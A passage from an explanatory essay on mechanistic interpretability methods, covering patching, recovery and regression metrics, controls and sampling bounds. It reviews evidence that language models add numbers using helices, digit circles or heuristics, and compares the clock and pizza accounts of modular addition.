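To test whether the network needs ĥ, the researcher removes ĥ and keeps r. If this ruins the output, the network needs something in ĥ. The reverse experiment removes r and keeps ĥ, and if this preserves the output, ĥ is enough. For a least-squares fit with an offset, r averages zero, so setting r to its average is the same as patching in the formula's value. If both ablations preserve the output, ĥ and r probably both carry the information. If neither does, the formula covers only part of what the network uses. The results also depend on the value that replaces the removed part.

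Ablation gives evidence about which information matters, but little about the equation. Removing a direction deletes whatever lies along it, so ablation can't distinguish between two formulas that use the same directions, even if they differ in every other way.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, show why it helps to test both a part and its complement. They asked a language model for a number between 1 and 30 and found a small change to one neuron that switched the answer from 17 to 15. To trace the effect, they replaced the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Replacing the output of one head brought back 17 and raised the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit by 0.153. Replacing the outputs of the other 31 heads in its layer also brought back 17, but raised the log-odds by only 0.034. Testing the complement thus showed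 that the head was not uniquely responsible for the answer, while measuring the log-odds showed that replacing it had a larger effect than replacing the other heads.

### Replacing a whole component

In a replacement test, the formula replaces a component of the network and computes the component's output from its input in every run. If the network still works, the formula can stand in for the component on the inputs tested. This does not show that the component computes its output the way the formula does, since two different procedures can give the same result.

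*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) sets a stricter test, in which the original and simplified networks must also agree after matching interventions on both. In one experiment, Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and reduced one of its hidden layers from 512 neurons to 256 by merging neurons with linear maps. Asiaee then swapped activations between runs on different images. The two networks gave the same answer 98.4% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

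### Measuring how well the prediction came true

Patching studies often use three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate with landmarks. The clean run is on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted run is on "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt with one activation copied from the clean run. In each run, Zhang and Nanda subtract the score for the rival answer, "Rome", from the score for "Paris", which cancels any effect that raises both scores equally. They call the result the logit difference, a term that Cirillo and colleagues used for the change in a single answer's score between runs. The effect of the patch is the rise in this difference from the corrupted run to the patched run. Dividing that rise by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives the normalised recovery:

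recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean score.

Probabilities measure a patch's effect less reliably than logits do. Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Two heads were already known to push the model away from the right name. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by much more than that. Patching one of the two heads changed the probability by −0.022, which was too small a change to reach the detection threshold of about −0.027. The logit measure detected both heads.

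Measuring recovery also shows how far the log-odds moved, even when the answer doesn't change. In Huang and Liu's experiment, changing the neuron lowered the log-odds of 7 over 5 from 0.390 to −0.030. Restoring part of the model's stored state from the unedited run raised them to 0.257, a recovery of 0.287/0.420, or 68%, and the answer went back to 17. Putting the edited state into the unedited run lowered the log-odds by almost the same amount, from 0.390 to 0.104, but the answer stayed at 17 because the log-odds never crossed zero.

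A quantitative formula, however, should be judged by how closely the measured recovery matches the recovery it predicts. If the formula predicts that a patch will close 40% of the gap, then closing 100% is a failure. The version of recovery that Asiaee uses also counts values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0, which hides overshooting and effects in the wrong direction.

Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the formula's prediction. It needs a baseline, because even a swap at a location the network ignores will sometimes give the predicted output. In the adding network that happens for 6.7% of pairs, which is how often two random pairs of digits have the same sum. In a task with only two possible answers, it could happen half the time.

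The strictest measure for a formula that predicts numbers is a regression of the observed change on the predicted change, over many interventions of different sizes:

observed = a + b · predicted + error

If the formula is right, the slope b is 1 and the intercept a is 0. A slope of 0 means the network does not use the quantity at that place. A slope between 0 and 1 means the effect is weaker than the formula claims, or that the intervention changed only one of several copies. A non-zero intercept means the output changes even when the formula predicts no change, which is often a sign that the intervention itself caused damage.

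Other measures can miss these errors. The formula in an earlier example gave u₁ an effect of 1.95 when the true effect was 1. It gets the direction right every time, and its predictions correlate perfectly with the observed changes, but the regression slope is 0.51. If the network's output were a choice among a few answers, the interchange accuracy might be high as well. The regression is strict because the formula must predict the right amount of change at every size of intervention.

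The slope and intercept can still look right when large errors cancel, so the researcher should report the scatter around the line too. The squared error that Emneby and colleagues use combines all three. With P as the average predicted change,

average of (observed − predicted)² = (a + (b − 1)P)² + (b − 1)² · Var(predicted) + Var(error)

This is zero only if the formula is exactly right. When it isn't zero, only the regression shows whether the error is a constant shift, a wrong size or scatter.

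The regression has to use changes in the output, not its levels. The network from the last section computes y = 2u and ignores v, a noisy copy of u. If a researcher adds 0.1 to v in every run, the formula y = 1.98v still predicts the level of y with an R² of about 0.98, because v still follows u. But the formula predicts that y will rise by 0.198, and y doesn't change.

*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) comes fairly close to this measure. The researchers multiplied a feature inside a network that runs auctions by a range of factors and fitted a line to the response in each auction. But their statistical test checked only whether the slope had the expected sign, and a formula should also predict how steep the line is.

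### Controls

Even a good score needs a baseline. A sham intervention provides one by running the whole procedure without the intended change. Writing an activation's own value back should leave the output unchanged, and any difference means there is a bug. Formulas need a second sham, in which the researcher writes in the formula's value ĥ for the unchanged input. Any effect then comes from the formula's misfit, and the researcher can subtract it. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* uses an equivalent baseline. Its features come from an autoencoder, which rebuilds activations imperfectly, so it compares the result of scaling each feature with the result of using a rebuilt activation in which the feature keeps its original strength.

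Shams also expose results caused by measurement bias. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered activations in language models and asked the models whether their computation had changed. A model that always answers yes is right on every altered run, but it also answers yes on every sham run. Ferrara therefore scored how well the answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs.

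A perturbation of equal impact tests whether any disturbance of similar strength would have had the same effect. Researchers often use a random direction of the same length, but Ferrara points out that a random direction usually disturbs the output less than a meaningful one, which makes the meaningful one look special. A better control adjusts the random direction until it disturbs the output as much as the meaningful one. This is difficult. Ferrara achieved it for one of eight models, overshot in a second, and used random directions of fixed length for the other six.

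Huang and Liu ran a related control using a second neuron whose contribution to the residual stream was the same size as that of their chosen neuron. They had predicted which way 36 changes to the chosen neuron would move the preference between 17 and 23, and 34 moved it as predicted by more than a preset minimum. Changes to the control neuron moved the preference in the predicted direction in 20 of 36 cases, in the opposite direction in two, and by too little to count in the rest. Their average effect was about a tenth of the chosen neuron's. A test that only predicts the direction of an effect is therefore rather easy to pass. Predicting the size as well would have clearly separated the two neurons.

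In a shuffled-target control, the researcher randomly reassigns the target values among the inputs and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and direction. If the shuffled version does well, the procedure is flexible enough to fit noise. This control is particularly important for distributed alignment search, which trains on intervention outcomes and so can learn to produce them. Ferrara used shuffling to check probes that detected altered activations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and none of 200 refits on shuffled labels did as well.

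Finally, comparing the extracted formula with a rival that has as many free parameters shows how much of the success depends on the formula's particular form. For a helix, the rival could be a polynomial with the same number of coefficients. Even a crude rival can score high. In Asiaee's digit-recognition experiment, keeping 256 randomly chosen neurons gave 95.4% agreement under the 10% swaps, against 98.4% for the carefully merged network. Reporting only the 98.4% would mislead readers about how much the careful merging achieved.

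### Choosing the values to write in

A researcher can impose a change on an activation, such as adding 0.5, or replace it with the value the network produced on another prompt. Huang and Liu distinguish these interventions because they measure different things. An imposed change shows how the network responds to a given value, while a replacement from another prompt shows how much of the natural difference between the two prompts passes through that activation. A neuron whose activation hardly varies among ordinary prompts can have a strong effect when a researcher changes it and still account for little of the variation between those prompts.

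Imposed changes suit the regression of observed on predicted change, because the researcher can choose their sizes and alter one quantity at a time. But a large enough change creates an off-distribution state. A borrowed value is one the network actually produces, although it may not fit with the rest of the run. It also includes everything else that differs between the two prompts at that location. An activation copied from the Eiffel Tower prompt may carry the country and the language as well as the city, so a formula that includes only the city would get credit for the effects of all three. If both kinds of intervention give a slope near 1, neither weakness is likely to explain the result.

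### Sampling and held-out interventions

A score such as 98.4% is an average over some set of inputs and interventions. Asiaee argues that researchers should declare the distributions of both in advance, because changing the distribution of interventions changes the claim being tested. The score fell from 98.4% to 55.9% entirely because more neurons were swapped at once. The choice of metric also mattered under the more severe swaps. In one set of runs, fidelity was 0.674 when measured by whether the answers matched and 0.578 when measured by the difference between the probability distributions. Under milder swaps, the metrics gave statistically indistinguishable results.

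The number of runs determines how precise the average is. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound due to Hoeffding guarantees a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400. The guarantee assumes that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. In practice, people check the results after a few hundred runs and stop when they look good, which makes the stated confidence too high.

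Asiaee handles this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so the researcher can check the results at any time. After 2,000 runs, the simple version has a margin of about 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the fixed-size bound. A better version uses a hypothetical gambler who bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever growing the money bet against it twentyfold, so the method rules out any value for which this happens. This method needs fewer runs when scores vary little. For a set of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, it needed 102 runs to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,875.

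Researchers also deliberately look for failures, which biases the average. To correct for this, Asiaee draws most interventions from the declared distribution and the rest from wherever failures seem likely, then weights each result by its declared probability divided by its actual probability of selection. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original quantity. However, this didn't reduce the number of runs needed in a comparison with five random seeds per method. Ordinary random sampling had the lowest median number of runs both for rejecting a bad explanation (88, against 118 and 201 for two adaptive methods) and for certifying a good one (1,217, against 3,800 and 1,708). When researchers try many candidate formulas or locations, they also have to correct for having picked the best. The simplest way is to divide the permitted error rate, δ, by the number of candidates.

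A confidence sequence can show that a formula achieves a recovery of 0.95 under the declared interventions, but Asiaee notes that it cannot show whether the formula captures the causal structure.

A related mistake is to conclude that a slope is 1 because it does not differ significantly from 1, since almost any slope meets that standard if there are few enough runs. Ferrara had the same problem when trying to show that language models could not detect changes to their activations, and used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect larger than a stated margin. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the models scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and the test put the score within 0.0015 of chance. The equivalent test for a formula would check whether the whole confidence interval for the slope lies between, say, 0.9 and 1.1.

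The final test should also use new interventions. A researcher who uses some interventions to choose the layer, the direction or the penalty λ has fitted the formula to them and needs others to test it. The held-out set should include new values and new combinations of values, since new prompts alone repeat the old dependences. For one of their tests, Huang and Liu fixed their predictions and the minimum effect before the runs, though only in an internal record. They included six prompts that had not been used to select the neurons. Changes to the chosen neuron had the predicted result in all 24 cases on the old prompts and in 10 of the 12 on the new ones.

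## Do language models use the number formulas fitted to them?

The evidence suggests that language models do use these formulas for small sums, though it is much stronger for how the models store numbers than for how they add them. The most thoroughly tested formula is the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b between 0 and 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models read a number in this range as a single token, so each number has one vector to explain at each layer. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

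### The helix and how it was fitted

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, to the residual stream after the first layer. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. These periods make sense for decimal numbers, since a wave of period 2 separates odd from even and a wave of period 10 tracks the last digit. The activations also rise almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 along the direction in which they vary most, then jump at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark added 100 to the list of periods, partly because that wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spectrum is slightly unreliable evidence, because the period-2 wave disappears if the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360.

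The resulting formula for the vector h on the token for a is

h = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix with one column of coefficients for each of the nine entries of B(a). With a single period this would be an ordinary helix, because the cosine and sine go round a circle while the linear term moves along the axis. With four periods there are four circles that share one axis. The numbers 27 and 37, for example, have the same position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, but differ on the circle of period 100 and along the axis. One of the nine entries does nothing, since sin(πa) is zero for every whole number.

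To fit C, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept the first 100 directions at each layer, found the coefficients by least squares, and converted the result back to the full size of the residual stream. The compression should lose no information, because 100 vectors can vary in at most 99 directions.

### Patching in the helix

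For the causal test, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem a′ + b, replaced the vector on the token for a′ with the helix's value for a, and measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b rose. At each layer, they averaged this logit difference over 100 pairs of problems the model could solve.

They compared the helix with four alternatives. The first, patching in the real vector for a, shows the most that any fit could be expected to achieve. The PCA version keeps only the first nine principal components of that vector. The circle is the helix without its linear term, and the polynomial uses the powers of a from 1 to 9. They also tried the formulas on five other tasks. The table gives the highest logit difference at any layer of GPT-J.

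| Task | Full layer | Helix | Circle | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a times 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

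For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the full layer's effect and the polynomial 37%. Dropping the helix's linear term reduces the effect only slightly, so most of the useful information is in the circles.

The comparison with PCA is the most impressive. The helix restores more of the answer than the first nine principal components do, even though it can't have a higher R² on these vectors, because no nine directions can explain more of the variance than those components. The variation that the helix captures therefore matters more for addition than some of the larger variation it leaves out. Ranking the two by fit alone would have favored PCA, even though it restores less of the answer.

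The helix scores lower than PCA on three tasks: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5, and solving for x. The gap is small for the equation but large for multiplication, and the polynomial matches the helix on division. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may use additional structure for these tasks. The remainder task is hard to interpret. A nine-term polynomial can't rise and fall a hundred times to track odd and even numbers, yet it scores 0.88 out of 0.98, so the score probably rises even when the patch doesn't supply the right parity.

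Three further checks support the result for addition. Patching in a helix refitted after randomly reassigning the numbers to the vectors had no relevant effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA when its predictions for the other 20% were patched in. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole vector, but like any ablation, this last check tests the directions and not the shape of the formula.

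### Would a lookup table pass the same test?

A table of the 100 recorded vectors would pass the basic patching test. The prompt always has the same wording and the model reads from left to right, so the vector on the token for *a* depends only on *a*. The table would therefore reproduce every vector and match the full layer's score of 8.34. This makes success at patching weak evidence for a helix in particular.

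The formula's compactness is the better evidence. Eight working functions of *a* replace a hundred stored vectors and perform much better than a nine-term polynomial. The withheld numbers also matter, because a table has no entry for an unrecorded number.

The scores in the table come from the helix with all four periods, so Kantamneni and Tegmark did not use patching scores to choose its periods. They did for the smaller helices, where they tried every combination of the four periods and kept the one with the highest average score, which makes the test of those helices partly circular. A milder concern about the full helix is that they settled on the four candidate periods after looking at activations from the same model.

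The patching test also changes all the entries of B(a) at once, because they are all functions of the same number. Some entries also determine others, since a number's last digit determines whether it is odd. Patching in helix(a) therefore can't show whether the model reads the period-2 wave separately or gets parity from the period-10 circle. A test that distinguishes these would have to combine the period-10 position of a number ending in 7 with the parity of an even number, which no natural input does.

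### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds numbers by adding angles, a procedure called the Clock algorithm in earlier work on small networks. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288, which add up to 540. Subtracting a full turn leaves 180 degrees, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15.

In their account, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt. MLPs 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The main evidence is another patching test, on the last token. At some layers, the nine terms of helix(a + b) restored more of the answer than the first 27 principal components of the real vector.

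This claim is stronger than the one about a alone. The 10,000 problems have only 199 possible sums, so the formula predicts that later layers can treat the vectors from 20 + 30 and 1 + 49 as the same. Testing this prediction is informative mostly in the middle of the network, because any model that adds correctly has to treat these problems alike just before the output. The result was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together, let it use other methods as well.

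They then tested individual attention heads. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. They replaced those 20 heads' outputs with formulas, using the helices for a and b for eleven heads, the helix for a + b for five, and a mixture for four. This kept almost 80% of the effect of the heads' real outputs.

For neurons, they fitted a formula to the number that enters each neuron's nonlinear function:

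N(a, b) = Σ c(t)·t + Σ c(T, t)·cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T)

Here t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for each of the four periods, so every neuron has 27 constants to fit. The researchers selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. When they kept these neurons at their real values and set all the others to their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. When they replaced the real values with the formula's, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of that performance, which is quite good for a formula with 27 constants covering 10,000 problems. But they compared the formula with the real values, so the result doesn't show how well another formula of the same size would have done.

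The step in the middle is missing. To get from the two helices to their sum, a model could use the identity

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it does something like this, but they could not isolate the computation. They know roughly what goes into MLPs 14 to 18 and what comes out. Several procedures could connect the two, and researchers have found at least one rival to the Clock in small networks trained on modular addition. So the claim that GPT-J represents a sum as a helix has direct causal support, while the claim that it gets there by rotating helices is a reasonable guess.

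GPT-J's mistakes are fairly consistent with it using the fitted formula. Of its wrong numeric answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. The answers that are 10 too low don't seem to come from failing to carry, because they were not significantly more common when adding the last digits required a carry. However, the final logits repeat with a period of 10, so the model also gives high scores to the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer.

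### Could the code be a line, or a set of digits?

The simplest alternative to the helix is a straight line. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on two sizes of LLaMA-2 and on Mistral-7B, using numbers of two to ten digits. The probes predicted the logarithm of each number with a high R² at every layer. But when the predictions were converted back into numbers, fewer than half were within 1% of the true value at every layer. When numbers range from tens to billions, a probe can easily get a high R² without being precise enough for arithmetic.

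Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, then did addition by adding points on that line and taking the nearest number. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. GPT-J would be far worse at addition if it relied only on this line.

The interventions by Zhu and colleagues also support a linear formula less than their title suggests. They pushed Mistral's activations along the probe's direction in six consecutive layers, and the model's answer increased in up to 73% of cases. But they counted any larger answer as a success, so they tested the direction of the effect but not its size.

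Their patching experiment is more informative. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, and a probe at the 7 in 5678 can read the running value, 567. They replaced the activation there with the one from the third digit of 9999. If the model used the running value, 5678 + 1234 should have become roughly 9998 + 1234, or 11,232. The model answered 6,932, which is 5698 + 1234, so the patch had changed only the digit. Patching the activations at the words around the numbers had almost no effect, even though probes could read the values there too.

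Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed that models keep a separate circle for each decimal digit. They first observed that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, which would be odd if it stored numbers as noisy points on a line. They then trained probes to find each digit's position on a circle. Averaged over layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below about 20%.

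To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and moved one digit to the opposite point on its circle, which should change the digit by 5. Moving the 7, for example, should change the answer from 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the predicted number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in 47% to 50%. A comparable edit along a linear direction gave the exact number less than 1% of the time.

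This is evidence that the circles matter, but the formula was still wrong in at least 85% of cases. The standard for "close" was also loose for the hundreds digit, where the answer could be off by nearly 100. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or may have moved some of the information elsewhere before the layer they edited. If the model represents numbers as a helix, for example, editing the digit's circle alone would leave it with contradictory information, because adding 5 to a number turns the period-10 circle halfway round but also switches the number between odd and even and moves it along the axis.

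The digit account and the helix overlap, since a circle for the last digit is the same as a wave of period 10, but they differ on the tens. If the tens digit has its own circle, 31 and 39 should be in the same place on it, whereas they are about 29 degrees apart on the helix's circle of period 100. Neither study patched in values that would decide between these predictions.

### A bag of heuristics

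In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 do arithmetic by combining many small rules rather than following one procedure. Each rule raises the logits of some plausible answers. For instance, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even or has a particular remainder. No single rule determines the answer, but several of them tend to raise the logit of the right one.

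They needed only about 200 neurons per layer to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's performance. They sorted 91% of these neurons into types of rule by checking whether the problems that activated a neuron were mostly the ones the rule covers. They then set all the neurons of one type to zero. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers started at 95% and fell by an average of 29%, more than on other problems. In a second experiment, they removed neurons whose rules applied to a given problem. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons that belonged to other rules.

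These ablations show that the neurons matter on the problems where they are active, but they are much weaker evidence for the rules themselves. Any labelling that picks out the neurons active on a given problem, including one based on waves, would do well on this test. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the more demanding test by writing their formula's values into the neurons. A similar replacement test for the heuristics would be useful.

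Nikankin and colleagues were less successful at predicting errors. They expected the model to fail on problems to which too few rules applied, but the problems it failed had more associated neurons than the ones it solved. The associated neurons did contribute slightly less to the right answer's logit when the model failed.

I think the disagreement is partly about what to call the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 3 fits both a heuristic and a wave of period 10. Nikankin and colleagues argue that waves are only part of the mechanism. Neurons tied to a range such as 150 to 180 are harder to fit into a helix with four periods.

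### Months and weekdays

Models also arrange things other than numbers in circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B place the days of the week on a circle, and the months on another. The circle of days is visible at many layers, but not all. An obvious guess is that a model works out "six months after August" by moving halfway round the circle of months.

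In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this guess in Llama-3.1-8B and found it was wrong. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. They used distributed alignment search to find where it does this. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% success. Just after it, they could swap the answer. But the last token had no circle of months at that point. Their probes found one reliably only from about layers 22 to 25.

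The study's best test uses different sums that lead to the same month. Both 3 and 15 stand for March, so they would be identical on a circle of twelve months. Feucht and colleagues took the activation from a month question and patched it into an ordinary addition problem. The model answered with the number that plain addition predicts in over 60% of cases, counting answers in which it added an extra 100. It gave different numbers for 3 and 15, and it never answered with a month. Patching also worked in the other direction. Activations from "6+8=" changed the answer to a month question to February.

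The circle of months describes the activations on the word "August" well, but the model doesn't use it for the addition. A researcher who fitted the circle there and assumed that the rest of the computation used it would have described the wrong algorithm.

The same study is also the most detailed follow-up to the helix. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to find waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used them to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only when they made the waves ten times as large as the model's own. If the answer depended on these waves alone, their natural size should have been enough. Feucht and colleagues take the need for larger waves as a sign that the waves may not fully control the later computation.

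They traced much of the addition to just 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Two of the neurons handle parity, and removing those two made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring number with the wrong parity. This gives some evidence for a separate period-2 wave, which patching in the whole helix could not do.

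This work also comes closer to showing the missing step in the Clock algorithm. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points at the correct angle for the sum. For questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through one set of weights and the other number through a second set, then multiply the results, as the trigonometric identity requires. But in plain addition, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both sets, so the model's use of the identity remains unproven there.

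A newer challenge is that a formula for a circle gives a vector for every angle, including those between Monday and Tuesday, but there are only seven days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) looked at weekdays at the end of short extracts from web pages and concluded that natural text does not systematically fill the gaps between days. It also found that vectors for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. The helix study used one fixed prompt for each model, so it could not have revealed any such scatter around the helix.

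### Carries can be read but not controlled

Schoolchildren add long numbers column by column and carry a 1 when a column reaches 10. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, represents this procedure as a causal model. For 57 + 66, the units digits give 3 and a carry, which is added to the tens digits to give 12. The carry is a natural variable to look for in a language model, especially since a model can have good number representations without a general method for adding. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a model whose periodic representations improved but whose accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits.

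*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used probes to look for carries in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from different stages of its training. The model writes out its working before it answers. At the end of the prompt, the probes predicted whether a given column would receive a carry, with 71% accuracy in the earlier version and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common answer would have given 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes did little or no better than such guessing.

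Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways. The first was to move the activation along the probe's direction, from the average for "carry" to the average for "no carry" or the reverse. This changed the odds of the predicted answer by less than 1% compared with moving the activation along random directions.

The second was distributed alignment search, trained on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems. Each pair differed in the carry into one column, and changing that carry should have altered exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the swap gave the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the earlier version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final one. The trained swap was a large edit, replacing about half of the dimensions of the residual stream. Finally, copying whole activations for the eight tokens before the relevant column never produced the full predicted answer in 64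 pairs.

The model may still have a carry variable. The alignment search may have missed it, since its success rates were only 3.1% and 9.4% even on the pairs used to tune it. Dalton mentions that the carry could be spread over several tokens or layers, or stored in a nonlinear form. If the model has already written "carry the 1" in its working, it can also attend to those words, whatever anyone does to the activations that follow. When Dalton blocked the final version's attention to both the sentence that produced a carry and the one that used it, its later digits changed more often than when he blocked its attention to two random sentences.

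The column method may also be the wrong description of how Olmo adds. A model that adds on a helix gets the last digit of the sum from the circle of period 10 and the sum's overall size from the longer wave and the linear term, without carrying. But the helix results cover only numbers below 100 that fit in a single token, and nobody has shown that Olmo adds four-digit numbers this way.

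## When two formulas fit the same network, can interventions decide between them?

In language models, nobody has yet shown how the waves for two numbers become the wave for their sum. Small networks trained only on arithmetic are easier to study, because a researcher can run every possible input and examine every neuron. Even there, researchers have proposed different formulas for the same kind of network, and each formula fits well and is supported by successful interventions. In one disagreement, the formulas predicted different numbers, and interventions and related measurements settled it. In another, the interventions gave the predicted results, but they give the same results in a network that cannot be using the proposed mechanism.

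### The cosine formula for modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with p = 113. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. The trained network's logit for each possible answer c was close to

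logit(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

The sum has five terms, for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, with weights αₖ fitted by regression. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single cosine would separate the answers poorly, because a wrong answer could score as high as 0.998. The five cosines peak together only at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

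With five fitted constants, the formula explains 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. Nanda and colleagues also found the step missing from the account of GPT-J. Since cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), the two products must have equal and opposite weights. Along the MLP direction that the output depends on for frequency k = 14, those weights were 44.6 and −43.6. There are ten such directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and a single wave in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance along each.

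For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing the activations of all 433 neurons with the formula's values raised the loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

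The work is thorough, but as in the GPT-J study, the team compared the formula only with the network's own values, not with a rival formula.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, supplied a rival. They use the name clock for the procedure above, which is the one proposed for GPT-J, and describe an alternative that they call the pizza. Both start by placing each number t on a circle at the point (cos wt, sin wt). The clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates. The pizza takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

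cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, some on one side and some on the other. Taking absolute values removes the difference between the sides, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t turns the half angle back into a full one. ReLU, the function in these networks that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, makes absolute values easy to compute, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two procedures give these logits for a single circle:

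clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For a given a and b, the extra factor in the pizza formula is the same for every c. Both formulas therefore rank the answers in the same order, unless the factor is zero. They disagree about how high the right answer scores. On an ordinary clock face, four pairs that add up to 6 show the difference:

| a and b | Clock score for 6 | Pizza score for 6 |
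|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 and 12 | 1 | 0 |

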